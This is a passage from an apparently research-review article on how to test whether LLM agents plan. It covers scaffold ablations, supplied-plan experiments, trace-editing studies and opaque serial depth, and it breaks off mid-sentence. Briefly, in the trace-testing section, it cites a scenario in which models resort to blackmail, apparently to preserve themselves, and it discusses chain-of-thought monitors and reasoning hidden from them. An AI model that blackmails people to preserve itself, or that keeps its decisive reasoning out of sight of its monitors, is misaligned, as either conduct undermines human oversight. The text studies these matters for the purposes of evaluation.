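The evidence is mixed on whether better models take over the scaffold's decisions, which would eventually let evaluators stop worrying about this confound. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix reported problems in existing software, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode, a full-featured scaffold, beat the minimal scaffold by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 with the strongest. On ProgramBench and a third benchmark, by contrast, only the stronger models consistently did better with OpenCode.

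Starace's results also depend on difficulty. Without the faulty runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on Level 1 was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, as Starace had predicted. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three models, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* offers a simple explanation: a stronger model leaves fewer errors for a scaffold to correct. This fits Level 1 of GAIA, where Opus already scored 83% with ReAct, but not SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by just 0.6 points even though the model solved only about a third of the tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairing reported bugs follows a fairly fixed workflow, which recent models may have learned in training. If so, the model no longer needs the scaffold to order the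 steps, but it may be repeating a learned workflow rather than planning.

Gai and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to do its scaffold's search itself. When trained on records of the searches, a model the same size as the one inside the scaffold never matched the whole system. Larger models did, and on an arithmetic task so did models that wrote longer chains of reasoning. Most of these models were tiny, but the researchers saw the same pattern with a language model on competition mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% with 85 calls per problem and about 36% when trained to do the work in one pass, while a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

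The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, argues that better models won't remove the dependence on the scaffold. A better model may make fewer errors, but the scaffold still controls what it sees after an error. The paper also notes that Anthropic redesigned Claude Code's components as its models improved instead of removing them. That is good evidence that complete products benefit from scaffolds, but it doesn't show that the model still needs help with planning.

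Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning, and so did Hu and colleagues. A model that writes a long reasoning trace before acting might plan in that trace and gain less from a scaffold's planning step, so their results may overstate how much current agents depend on such a step. For now, evaluators have to repeat the test for each model and type of task.

### Removing the scaffold one decision at a time

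Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends removing a component and rerunning the evaluation. Repeating this step produces a ladder from the full scaffold down to a bare tool loop. For the Lisbon agent it might look like this:

| Version | Change from the version above |
|---|---|
| 1. Full scaffold | None |
| 2. No ranking | Code still fetches every price, but lists them in random order without totals |
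| 3. No fixed steps | The model receives the whole trip at once |
| 4. No planning prompts | The prompt no longer asks for a plan or a comparison, but code still records prices and bookings |
| 5. No checks or retries | The model sees its errors and has to deal with them |
| 6. Bare tool loop | The model has only the task, the tools and the plain history of calls and results |

The model takes over the planning decisions in versions 2 to 4, so an evaluator who only wants to test planning can stop at version 4. The last two versions test whether the model can also execute without help. Removing that help first would make the planning results harder to interpret, because more runs would fail before the agent reached the planning decision being tested.

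Ablation results can be hard to interpret because one component often does several jobs. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces biology models from published code and then tests which of their parts matter. When the researchers merged the system's separate planner and executor into one agent, success fell from 88.9% to 65.4%. They attribute the drop partly to trouble managing context, so it doesn't measure the value of planning alone. The merged agent had to keep everything in one history, and it might have failed for that reason even with a perfect plan.

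The to-do list that Hu and colleagues tested has the same ambiguity. Their scaffold puts the current list back into the prompt, so the list also reminds the model what it has finished. Adding the list increased Qwen3.7-Max's output by 40%, so the extra writing might have helped too. Formatting can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues found that one of τ-bench's standard scaffolds ends the run if the model writes a malformed tool call, while another tolerates the same mistake. A model could lose points in the first scaffold without making a bad decision.

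The remedy is to replace a component with something that does its other jobs. For a to-do list, the evaluator can run three versions of the agent. One keeps the list, one replaces it with an automatic record of finished steps and known prices, similar in length and in the same place, and one has neither. If the list and the record work equally well and both beat having neither, the list was probably helping as memory. If the list does better than the record, the plan itself may be helping.

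The evaluator should also run every version on both easy and late-flight trips, with all the prices available from the start. Suppose the full scaffold passes 97% of each. If removing the ranking leaves the easy trips at 97% but cuts the late-flight trips to zero, the scaffold had been doing the lookahead. If both fall to 80%, the problem is more likely to be the model's memory or formatting, because easy trips don't require lookahead.

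Components also interact, so the effect of removing one can depend on which others have already been removed. For Qwen3.7-Max, the separate gains from file tools and benchmark-specific subagents add up to 10.5 points, but all the components together added only 7.4. An evaluator can check for this by removing each component from the full scaffold and adding it alone to the bare one. If the two estimates differ a lot, no single number describes the component's effect.

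Small samples can hide these effects. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 15 τ-bench tasks, its score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the scaffold. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867. Half of the apparent scaffold effect could therefore be variation between runs, so an evaluator should measure that variation on the full scaffold before removing any part of it.

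## Supplying the plan to separate planning failures from execution failures

Even under a bare scaffold, a failed run doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong steps or carried out the right ones badly. An evaluator can find out by supplying a correct plan and running the task again. For the late-flight trip to Lisbon, the plan is to buy the €130 flight, then a €5 train ticket, then a night in the €110 hotel. A greedy agent that gets 99% of its bookings right always fails this trip without the plan but passes 97% of the time with it. The plan doesn't help an agent that already compares itineraries and fails only because it mistypes dates.

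### What each condition isolates

Supplying a plan also makes the prompt longer and may remind the agent of rules it would otherwise forget. A full experiment therefore runs the same model, tools and tasks under five conditions: no plan, a plan the agent writes before acting, a correct plan, another model's plan, and a shuffled plan as a control.

| Comparison | What a difference measures |
|---|---|
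| Correct plan against no plan | The whole effect of supplying a plan, including the extra text |
| Shuffled plan against no plan | The effect of the extra text |
| Correct plan against shuffled plan | The effect of the plan's content |
| Own plan against no plan | The effect of making the agent write a plan first |
| Correct plan against own plan | What the agent loses through faults in its own plans |
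| Another model's plan against own plan | Which model plans better for this agent |

*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) lists filler of matching length, shuffled plans and paraphrases among the controls an evaluator needs to isolate the effect of a plan's content. If the evaluator shuffles only the steps of the Lisbon plan, the agent can still read that it should buy the €130 flight, which was the only hard decision, so the control for this trip should scramble the words and leave out the fare.

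Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, ran four of the conditions on retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Their control replaced the real plan with the same number of shuffled words from the store's policy. Agents with a prewritten plan succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than agents with the control (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). Agents with the control succeeded 1.9 points more often than agents with no plan, which could easily be chance. The prewritten plans helped by 13 points on the more complex tasks and by 2 on the rest.

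An agent can also write a good plan and then abandon it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents preserved the structure of their declared plans in only 22 to 45% of runs. Software that enforced the structure raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, the household game, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The evaluator should check that an agent followed its own plan before blaming that plan for a failure.

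Experiments that swap planners have given opposite results on different tasks. In *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark that pairs a planning model with an executing model, the planner mattered more than the executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the score stayed at about 30% whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a scripted planner in a robot-manipulation system, and each succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes. The scripted planner did better only in 15 further episodes in which the experimenters corrupted the planner's output. The tie shows that planning didn't limit the robot on those tasks, but the tasks may have needed very little planning.

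### The plan-given ratio

Let U be the success rate without a plan and G the success rate with a correct one. If an agent can succeed only by finding a correct plan and then executing it, U is the probability of finding a plan multiplied by the probability of executing it. G is the probability of executing it, so

U / G = probability of finding a correct plan

Suppose a new version of an agent raises unaided success from 0.30 to 0.45.

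| Version | No plan | Correct plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| New | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| New, if only planning had improved | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Both versions find a correct plan half the time, so the gain is in execution. However, with 100 independent runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the change in the ratio is about ±0.2, so a moderate improvement in planning could go unnoticed.

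Averaging over different kinds of task can also distort the ratio. For example, a benchmark might be split equally between two kinds. The agent always finds the plan for the first kind and executes it correctly 90% of the time. It never finds the plan for the second kind, but would execute it correctly 30% of the time if given it. U is then 0.45 and G is 0.60, so the ratio is 0.75 although the agent finds only half the plans. The evaluator should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each kind of task. A ratio clearly above 1 is not a probability, and it means that the supplied plan made the agent worse.

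### Testing execution alone

In an experiment published in September 2025, Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave a language model a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −7, the correct answers are 12 and then 5. The words are the plan, because they determine what the model looks up next, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

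Seven models first answered without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. By the compounding formula, a model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have stayed above 50% for about 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even with a perfect history, so the length of the history accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large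 models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Self-conditioning can make the plan-given ratio count part of an execution problem as a planning failure. An agent without a plan may take wrong steps early, and having those mistakes in its history can make its later execution worse. A correct plan prevents some of these mistakes, so the agent also executes better.

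Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Dropping earlier traces from the history may also have helped the models treat each turn independently. In models without traces, deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

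Reasoning traces also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers supplied many words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. With a trace, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Addition is an unusually forgiving test, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

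Those scores are for 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how far current models can get. Two studies from autumn 2026 add detail about how execution fails. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the Qwen3 models again with blocks of text inserted into their context. The blocks damaged a counter that the model had to update at every step far more than they damaged the processing within each step.

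The other study, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text. The prompt supplied the procedure, which takes 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly from each round to the next. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those (62%) got it right. Another 71 runs there produced no hash. Counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but they include development runs that the researchers stopped themselves.

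The result depended heavily on whether the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning. Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed that reasoning. Putting the same text in the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. So even when the model is given the procedure, a test of execution can partly measure how the scaffold stores the model's reasoning.

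### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the best-known case of researchers interpreting an execution failure as a reasoning failure. The researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger: the Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocksworld and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat under rules about who may be together. Beyond a certain size, accuracy on each puzzle fell to almost zero. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general reasoning abilities.

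Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This surprised the researchers, because following an algorithm should take much less computation than discovering one, and they treated it as further evidence of limited reasoning. But if supplying a correct plan makes no difference, the lack of one probably wasn't the problem. Sinha and colleagues reach the same conclusion and point out that the models begin by following the right plan for many moves. The disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning", which Shojaee and colleagues use to include reliably following logical steps.

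Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects that long Tower of Hanoi solutions may not fit within a model's output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for solutions with up to 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs, but suggests that they cut their answers short even though they had room left. One model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

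In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first 100 of about 1,000 with ten. Shortening an answer wouldn't by itself cause such an early error. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with about eight or more discs, so output limits can't fully explain the failures.

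Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could plan, because the Hanoi algorithm is famous and a model can recall it.

The objection to River Crossing was that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the original study had scored those attempts as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them but noted that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves were valid only up to about the fourth. Accumulated slips are unlikely to explain failure on such a short puzzle, since an agent with 99% accuracy per move would complete it about 90% of the time. A correct plan might therefore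 have helped most in River Crossing, but the experiment that gave models the algorithm covered only Hanoi and Checkers Jumping.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. These versions are much shorter but have far fewer ways to succeed, so the difficulty here depends more on how hard a valid route is to find than on how long it is.

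The sudden drop in accuracy doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning either. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suppose that small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which selects relevant earlier text, until the model outputs a wrong token. Their formula predicts accuracy near 100% on short tasks and a steep fall as tasks get longer. It fits most of their results on eight repetitive tasks, including Hanoi, and some of the prompts supplied the algorithm. The fit shows that execution errors alone could produce a collapse, though it doesn't establish the cause.

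*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still interprets models' collapse on nine puzzles as a failure of reasoning. It treats each extra Hanoi disc as an increase in the planning horizon, although the standard rule for solving the puzzle needs no lookahead at any size. The sizes at which the 2025 models collapsed are also out of date, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans of hundreds of steps in Corrêa and colleagues' planning-competition tests.

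An evaluator can also help with execution and leave the planning to the model. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a list of the valid moves at each position of a board puzzle, along with their previous move. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. Illegal moves can't explain these failures, so this is better evidence of a planning failure than the Hanoi results. But the models still had to remember which positions they had visited, so memory may have contributed.

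### How a supplied plan can mislead

A plan leaks when it includes results that the agent should have to obtain itself. If a coding plan quotes the corrected line, the agent has almost nothing left to execute. G rises, the ratio falls, and the agent looks like a worse planner than it is. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by supplying the words but not their numbers. In the retail experiment by Zhang and colleagues, there is no record of what information whoever wrote the plans had, so leaks could account for some of the 7-point gain. An evaluator can check for leaks by turning off the tools that fetch information and seeing whether the agent can still finish the task.

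A supplied plan can also be too coarse to rule out planning failures. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave web agents plans based on human experts' notes. GPT-5-nano still completed only 36% of tasks, and they conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. There is plenty of evidence of execution trouble, since 34% of the agent's actions changed nothing on the page. But the plans averaged only three subgoals for about seven actions, so the agent still had to plan how to reach each subgoal. Breaking a failed subgoal into smaller steps often made it achievable. Some of the failures that the paper attributes to execution may therefore be failures of planning at a finer level.

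Giving a model only part of the correct information can lower its accuracy. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on a reachability task with increasing amounts of correct information. Its accuracy was 55% with no help, 37% with partial information and 70% with complete information. If an evaluator had tried only the partial version, the model would have seemed unable to use a plan.

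Plans can also fail because they don't suit the model. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software bugs. Its standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Removing the whole plan lowered success for all four models, but removing one phase could hurt even more. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls on 349 of 497 bugs, so the changed prompt had disrupted the model's tool-call formatting as well as its strategy. Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first even when the plan told it to patch first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success, which suggests that agents sometimes lose track of a plan they could otherwise follow.

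Conversely, a plan that matches the agent's usual behaviour has little room to make a difference, as *The Default Trap* (2026) points out. Removing it may therefore have almost no effect, even if the task needs a plan. To test execution, the evaluator can supply plans from the agent's own successful runs, which the agent should find easy to follow, and check whether paraphrased versions work equally well. Such plans exist only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

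A fixed plan is least suitable when the right steps depend on facts the agent discovers along the way. If the Lisbon hotel sells out while the agent is buying its flight, the agent will fail even if it follows the original plan perfectly. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with some bugs that agents fixed only without the standard plan. When given the plan, the agents followed its instruction to reproduce the bug, but they wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the patch to satisfy it. In the web experiments, Aghzal and colleagues let agents revise their own plans after exploring the site. The revised plans were less like the human ones, yet the agents completed more of their subgoals.

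For tasks like these, a solver or a human expert can supply the correct next step from whatever state the agent has reached. If the agent does much better with these updated steps than with the fixed plan, the evaluator was counting failures to replan as execution failures in the fixed-plan condition.

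## Testing whether a written reasoning trace determines the action

Before an agent books a trip to Lisbon, it may write that the late €90 flight would require an €80 taxi and bring the total to €280. This is evidence of planning only if what the agent writes about later steps affects which flight it chooses. It might have bought the €130 flight whatever it wrote.

A written reasoning trace sometimes clearly doesn't determine the action. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives an example in which a chess model considers moving its king to f2, writes vaguely about activating its rooks, and then plays b2b3, a move it hadn't discussed. Models can also learn to write text that looks like reasoning but isn't valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated maths problems still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar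 kinds, although they never wrote a valid trace.

### Turning traces into search trees

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this question using four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers had 27 models play 1,404 games. Closed models such as GPT-5 return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 full traces from the other 14 models.

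GPT-5 read each trace and extracted the moves the player had explicitly considered. If a player wrote that it could play (2,4) and that its opponent might then reply at (1,3) or (2,2), GPT-5 produced a tree with one candidate move and two replies. Depth is measured in plies, or single moves by either player, so the replies are at depth two. GPT-5 had to leave out squares that the player mentioned only to describe the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found 18.1 per trace, while a human annotator found 6.3 moves under consideration.

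To validate the extractor, the researchers compared its trees with hand-made ones for 140 traces, using

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree)

The average was 0.956. The two trees were identical for 75% of traces and had the same maximum depth for 98.6%. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth one and 84% at depth four. It also added more wrong moves at depth four, which kept the totals close to the human ones. The check matters because an extractor that missed deep moves would make any agent seem to plan fewer moves ahead than it did.

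The trees extracted from the traces had an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. For people, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated a depth of four to six in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The human estimate comes from fitting a search program to people's moves. It is higher than players' own accounts suggest, and it drops if the program stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. It also describes people with some practice, whereas *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes much shallower lookahead in beginners. The trees leave out any lookahead a language model does without writing it down.

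### Comparing the trees with the moves

Chen and colleagues then tested four rules for predicting a player's move. All four score a position by counting features of both players' pieces, such as pieces near the centre and two or three in a row. The researchers fitted the feature weights separately for each language model and each rule.

Suppose a trace considers moves A and B, with two possible replies to each. Higher scores are better for the player.

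| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 and −4 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 4 and 1 | 1 |

The full-tree rule uses minimax, which assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. It therefore values A at −4 and B at 1, and prefers B. The myopic rule uses only the score right after each move, so it prefers A. The discount rule combines the two values:

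V = (1 − γ) × (score right after the move) + γ × (minimax value)

In this example it switches from A to B when γ rises above 0.375. The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move, so its top-scoring move might be C, which the player never mentioned.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. It alone correctly predicted the move on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree rule. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. The myopic rule also beat the no-tree rule, so the candidate moves listed in a trace do help predict the choice. To check the method, Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from the myopic and full-tree rules. Their fitting procedure identified the correct rule both times for 12 of the 13 models, and the exception had the least data.

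More seriously, the fitted scores may capture some of the lookahead. Suppose the opponent has three in a row with an open end. A player that thinks one reply ahead will see that it must block. But the myopic rule also predicts the block if it puts a large negative weight on an opponent's three in a row, so it can fit the moves of a player that did look ahead. This is a practical concern because models whose fitted weights gave more importance to the opponent's threats also won more games.

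Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of features, and the myopic rule still fitted better for every model. For three models, however, γ rose from near zero to 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. The general features also count an opponent's three in a line, so they could still be absorbing the effect of lookahead. The trees are incomplete in another way, because they record which moves a player considered but not what it concluded about them.

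### Deleting the lookahead

The researchers also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on fitted scores. They deleted parts of three models' traces, gave each model its edited trace, and made it choose a move without further reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the paragraphs so that the researchers could delete everything about one candidate move. They always removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision. Removing only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves.

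| What else they deleted | Moves changed when they edited the analysis of the chosen move | Moves changed when they edited the longest analysis of another move |
|---|---|---|
| The whole analysis | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, except paragraphs that mention only the player's own candidate moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, except that paragraphs mentioning only the opponent's replies also stay | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

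Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often led the model to choose a different one, which is good evidence that the traces affect the moves. Most of the effect disappeared once the model could read the paragraphs about its own candidate moves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the paragraphs that remained may contain the results of the lookahead. In the Lisbon trace, the model might calculate the taxi fare and then write that the €130 flight is better. If the evaluator deletes the calculation but leaves that sentence, the model will still buy the €130 flight, even though the calculation was the reason for the sentence. The experiment shows that the final choice rarely depends on rereading the deeper analysis. To find out whether that analysis shaped the rest of the trace,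 the evaluator would have to remove it and have the model regenerate everything after it.

### Why more search still led to more wins

Models with larger search trees won more games, even though deeper analysis had little effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to breadth, the number of first moves a model considers. In a regression with both measures, breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025) and depth didn't (p = 0.82).

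Considering more moves can help an agent even if it never looks ahead. Suppose 20 squares are empty and only one blocks a loss. An agent that considers four squares at random has a 20% chance of including that square, and an agent that considers ten has a 50% chance. Both might recognise the block as soon as they consider it.

The regression is weak evidence against depth, though, because it compares only 14 models, and those with broader trees also tended to have deeper ones. GPT-OSS-120B allows a better-controlled comparison because the researchers ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. The higher setting produced larger trees and more wins, but it may also have helped the model read the board, which it received as a compressed string of letters and numbers.

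The games may also have contained few positions that reward searching deeply. An evaluator could use a solver to find positions in which the most attractive move loses several plies later, then repeat the deletion experiment on those. Newer models and other tasks would also be worth testing, since the study covers one game and models from 2025 or earlier.

### Designing a test for an agent's trace

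The same approach works for agents in general. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the basic test: replace one step of the reasoning, rerun the agent from that point and compare the results. To test planning, the evaluator should choose a decision with at least two possible actions and keep everything before it fixed. Rerunning the agent with no edit shows how often its action changes by chance. After an edit, the evaluator can ask for the action immediately to measure the passage's direct effect, or have the model write the rest of the trace first to include the effect on later reasoning as well.

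Deleting a passage is the simplest edit, but if the action doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or changing a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. The model may also write the deleted idea again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this repetition by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They used a scenario in which models often resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and removing them made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

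Deleting a passage is also a weak test of its influence when the passage recommends what the agent would do anyway, as with some of the supplied plans in *The Default Trap*. In one experiment, a customer-service agent chose which of two records to read first. It read record A first 91% of the time with a plan that favoured A, 85% with no plan and 0.3% with a plan that favoured B. Deleting the plan for A changed the rate by only six points, while replacing it with the plan for B changed it by 91. The same problem can arise with a plan the agent writes in its own trace.

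An evaluator can instead alter a passage so that it implies a different action. In the Lisbon trace, the evaluator could change the taxi fare from €80 to €8 and the total from €280 to €208. An agent that relies on the trace should now buy the €90 flight. If it still buys the €130 flight, it may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed that the fare doesn't match its earlier search result. The evaluator can tell these two cases apart more easily by letting the agent continue writing, since the agent may point out the error.

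Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 models in *Breaking the Chain*, with tasks such as filling in a marking rubric and adding up the score. Each edit to the rubric implied one correct new score. On three of the four datasets, the share of cases in which the answer matched the intermediate work both before and after an edit was 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit. The gap largely disappeared when a tool calculated the answer from the edited work, so the models' apparent disregard for that work was partly a failure of execution.

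A replacement passage is better if the model could have written it itself. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other traces, usually had little effect on blackmail. Alternatives sampled from the model at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. For the Lisbon trip, the evaluator could resample the trace until the model overlooks the taxi, and then see which flight it buys.

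Having a person or another model judge which passages matter is not a safe substitute for these experiments. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, resampled maths solutions 50 times from each step. In one solution, two sentences began by suggesting a possible error in the setup. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the accuracy that the resampling data allowed.

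### When traces are most likely to matter

Traces tend to have more influence when a task is hard for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a correct solution and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error explained little of the difference. Numerical errors inserted into difficult multistep arithmetic led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases.

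Studies of models' internal states give similar results. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures how far a trace lags behind the answer that researchers can already read from the model's activations. For DeepSeek-R1, this measure was 0.417 on MMLU, a fairly easy test of general knowledge, and 0.012 on difficult science questions. On three tasks that required combining several steps, researchers in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* could predict the answer no better than chance until late in the trace, when their accuracy rose above 90%.

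Difficulty doesn't always have this effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups. They replaced a model's activations at one stated step with those from a version of the chain in which that step had a different result, then checked whether the final answer changed to match. The larger model's answer did so about 77% of the time, regardless of the chain's length. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

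Editing the text itself changed the larger model's answer as predicted in 88% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's internal computation relies on its stated steps. But text editing is the more direct test of whether the written trace affects the action, because the model rereading the text is one way the trace can have an effect.

The share of written steps that are necessary also depends on the type of model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a share below 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on grade-school maths. These figures come from deleting single steps, so they probably understate the influence of longer passages.

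Since a trace's influence varies so much, an evaluator has to test it on the decisions that supposedly require planning. A model could ignore its trace on the easy Lisbon trip and still buy the right ticket, but this would reveal little about whether it uses its trace on the late-flight trip. The evaluator should also test more than one action in a run. *Plans Fade Fast* reports that a written plan's effect on the internal state of Llama-3.1-70B was about four times smaller at the second action after the plan than at the first. The plan could still affect later actions indirectly, through the steps the agent has already taken.

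Traces can be useful to someone monitoring an agent even if many of their sentences have no effect on what it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that, for most frontier reasoning models, reading the traces detected the targeted behaviour fairly reliably, and much better than looking only at actions and final answers. But a trace can reveal what an agent is about to do without containing the calculation that led to the decision. Outside evaluators can't check for this by editing the full trace if a closed model shows only summaries. They can still change a late fact in a tool's output, such as the taxi fare, and see whether the first purchase changes, but this tests the whole model and not the role of its written reasoning.

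## Testing what remains when the model cannot write its reasoning

Editing a trace shows whether a model uses what it writes. To find out how far a model can look ahead without writing, an evaluator has to prevent it from writing a trace and ask for the action immediately. In the late-flight trip, the model would read every price and then name a flight. If it reliably picks the €130 flight or the €90 flight, whichever is right, it must be working out the difference in its activations.

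### Why writing adds computation

In the star graph with centre 7 and target 8, one layer of a transformer might find that 8 connects to 1, and a later layer might find that 1 connects to 5. On a long enough branch, the model runs out of layers. But if it writes down "1", it can read that back and use all its layers for the next lookup.

Opaque serial depth measures this limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it by treating the network as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers and finding the longest path between points that a person can read, such as tokens. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. The exact definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit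 is usually intractable, so the researchers calculate upper bounds.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds run from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These figures count elementary operations, not steps of lookahead. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version of the measure with a specific standard for what counts as readable. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, gives this approximation for a standard transformer:

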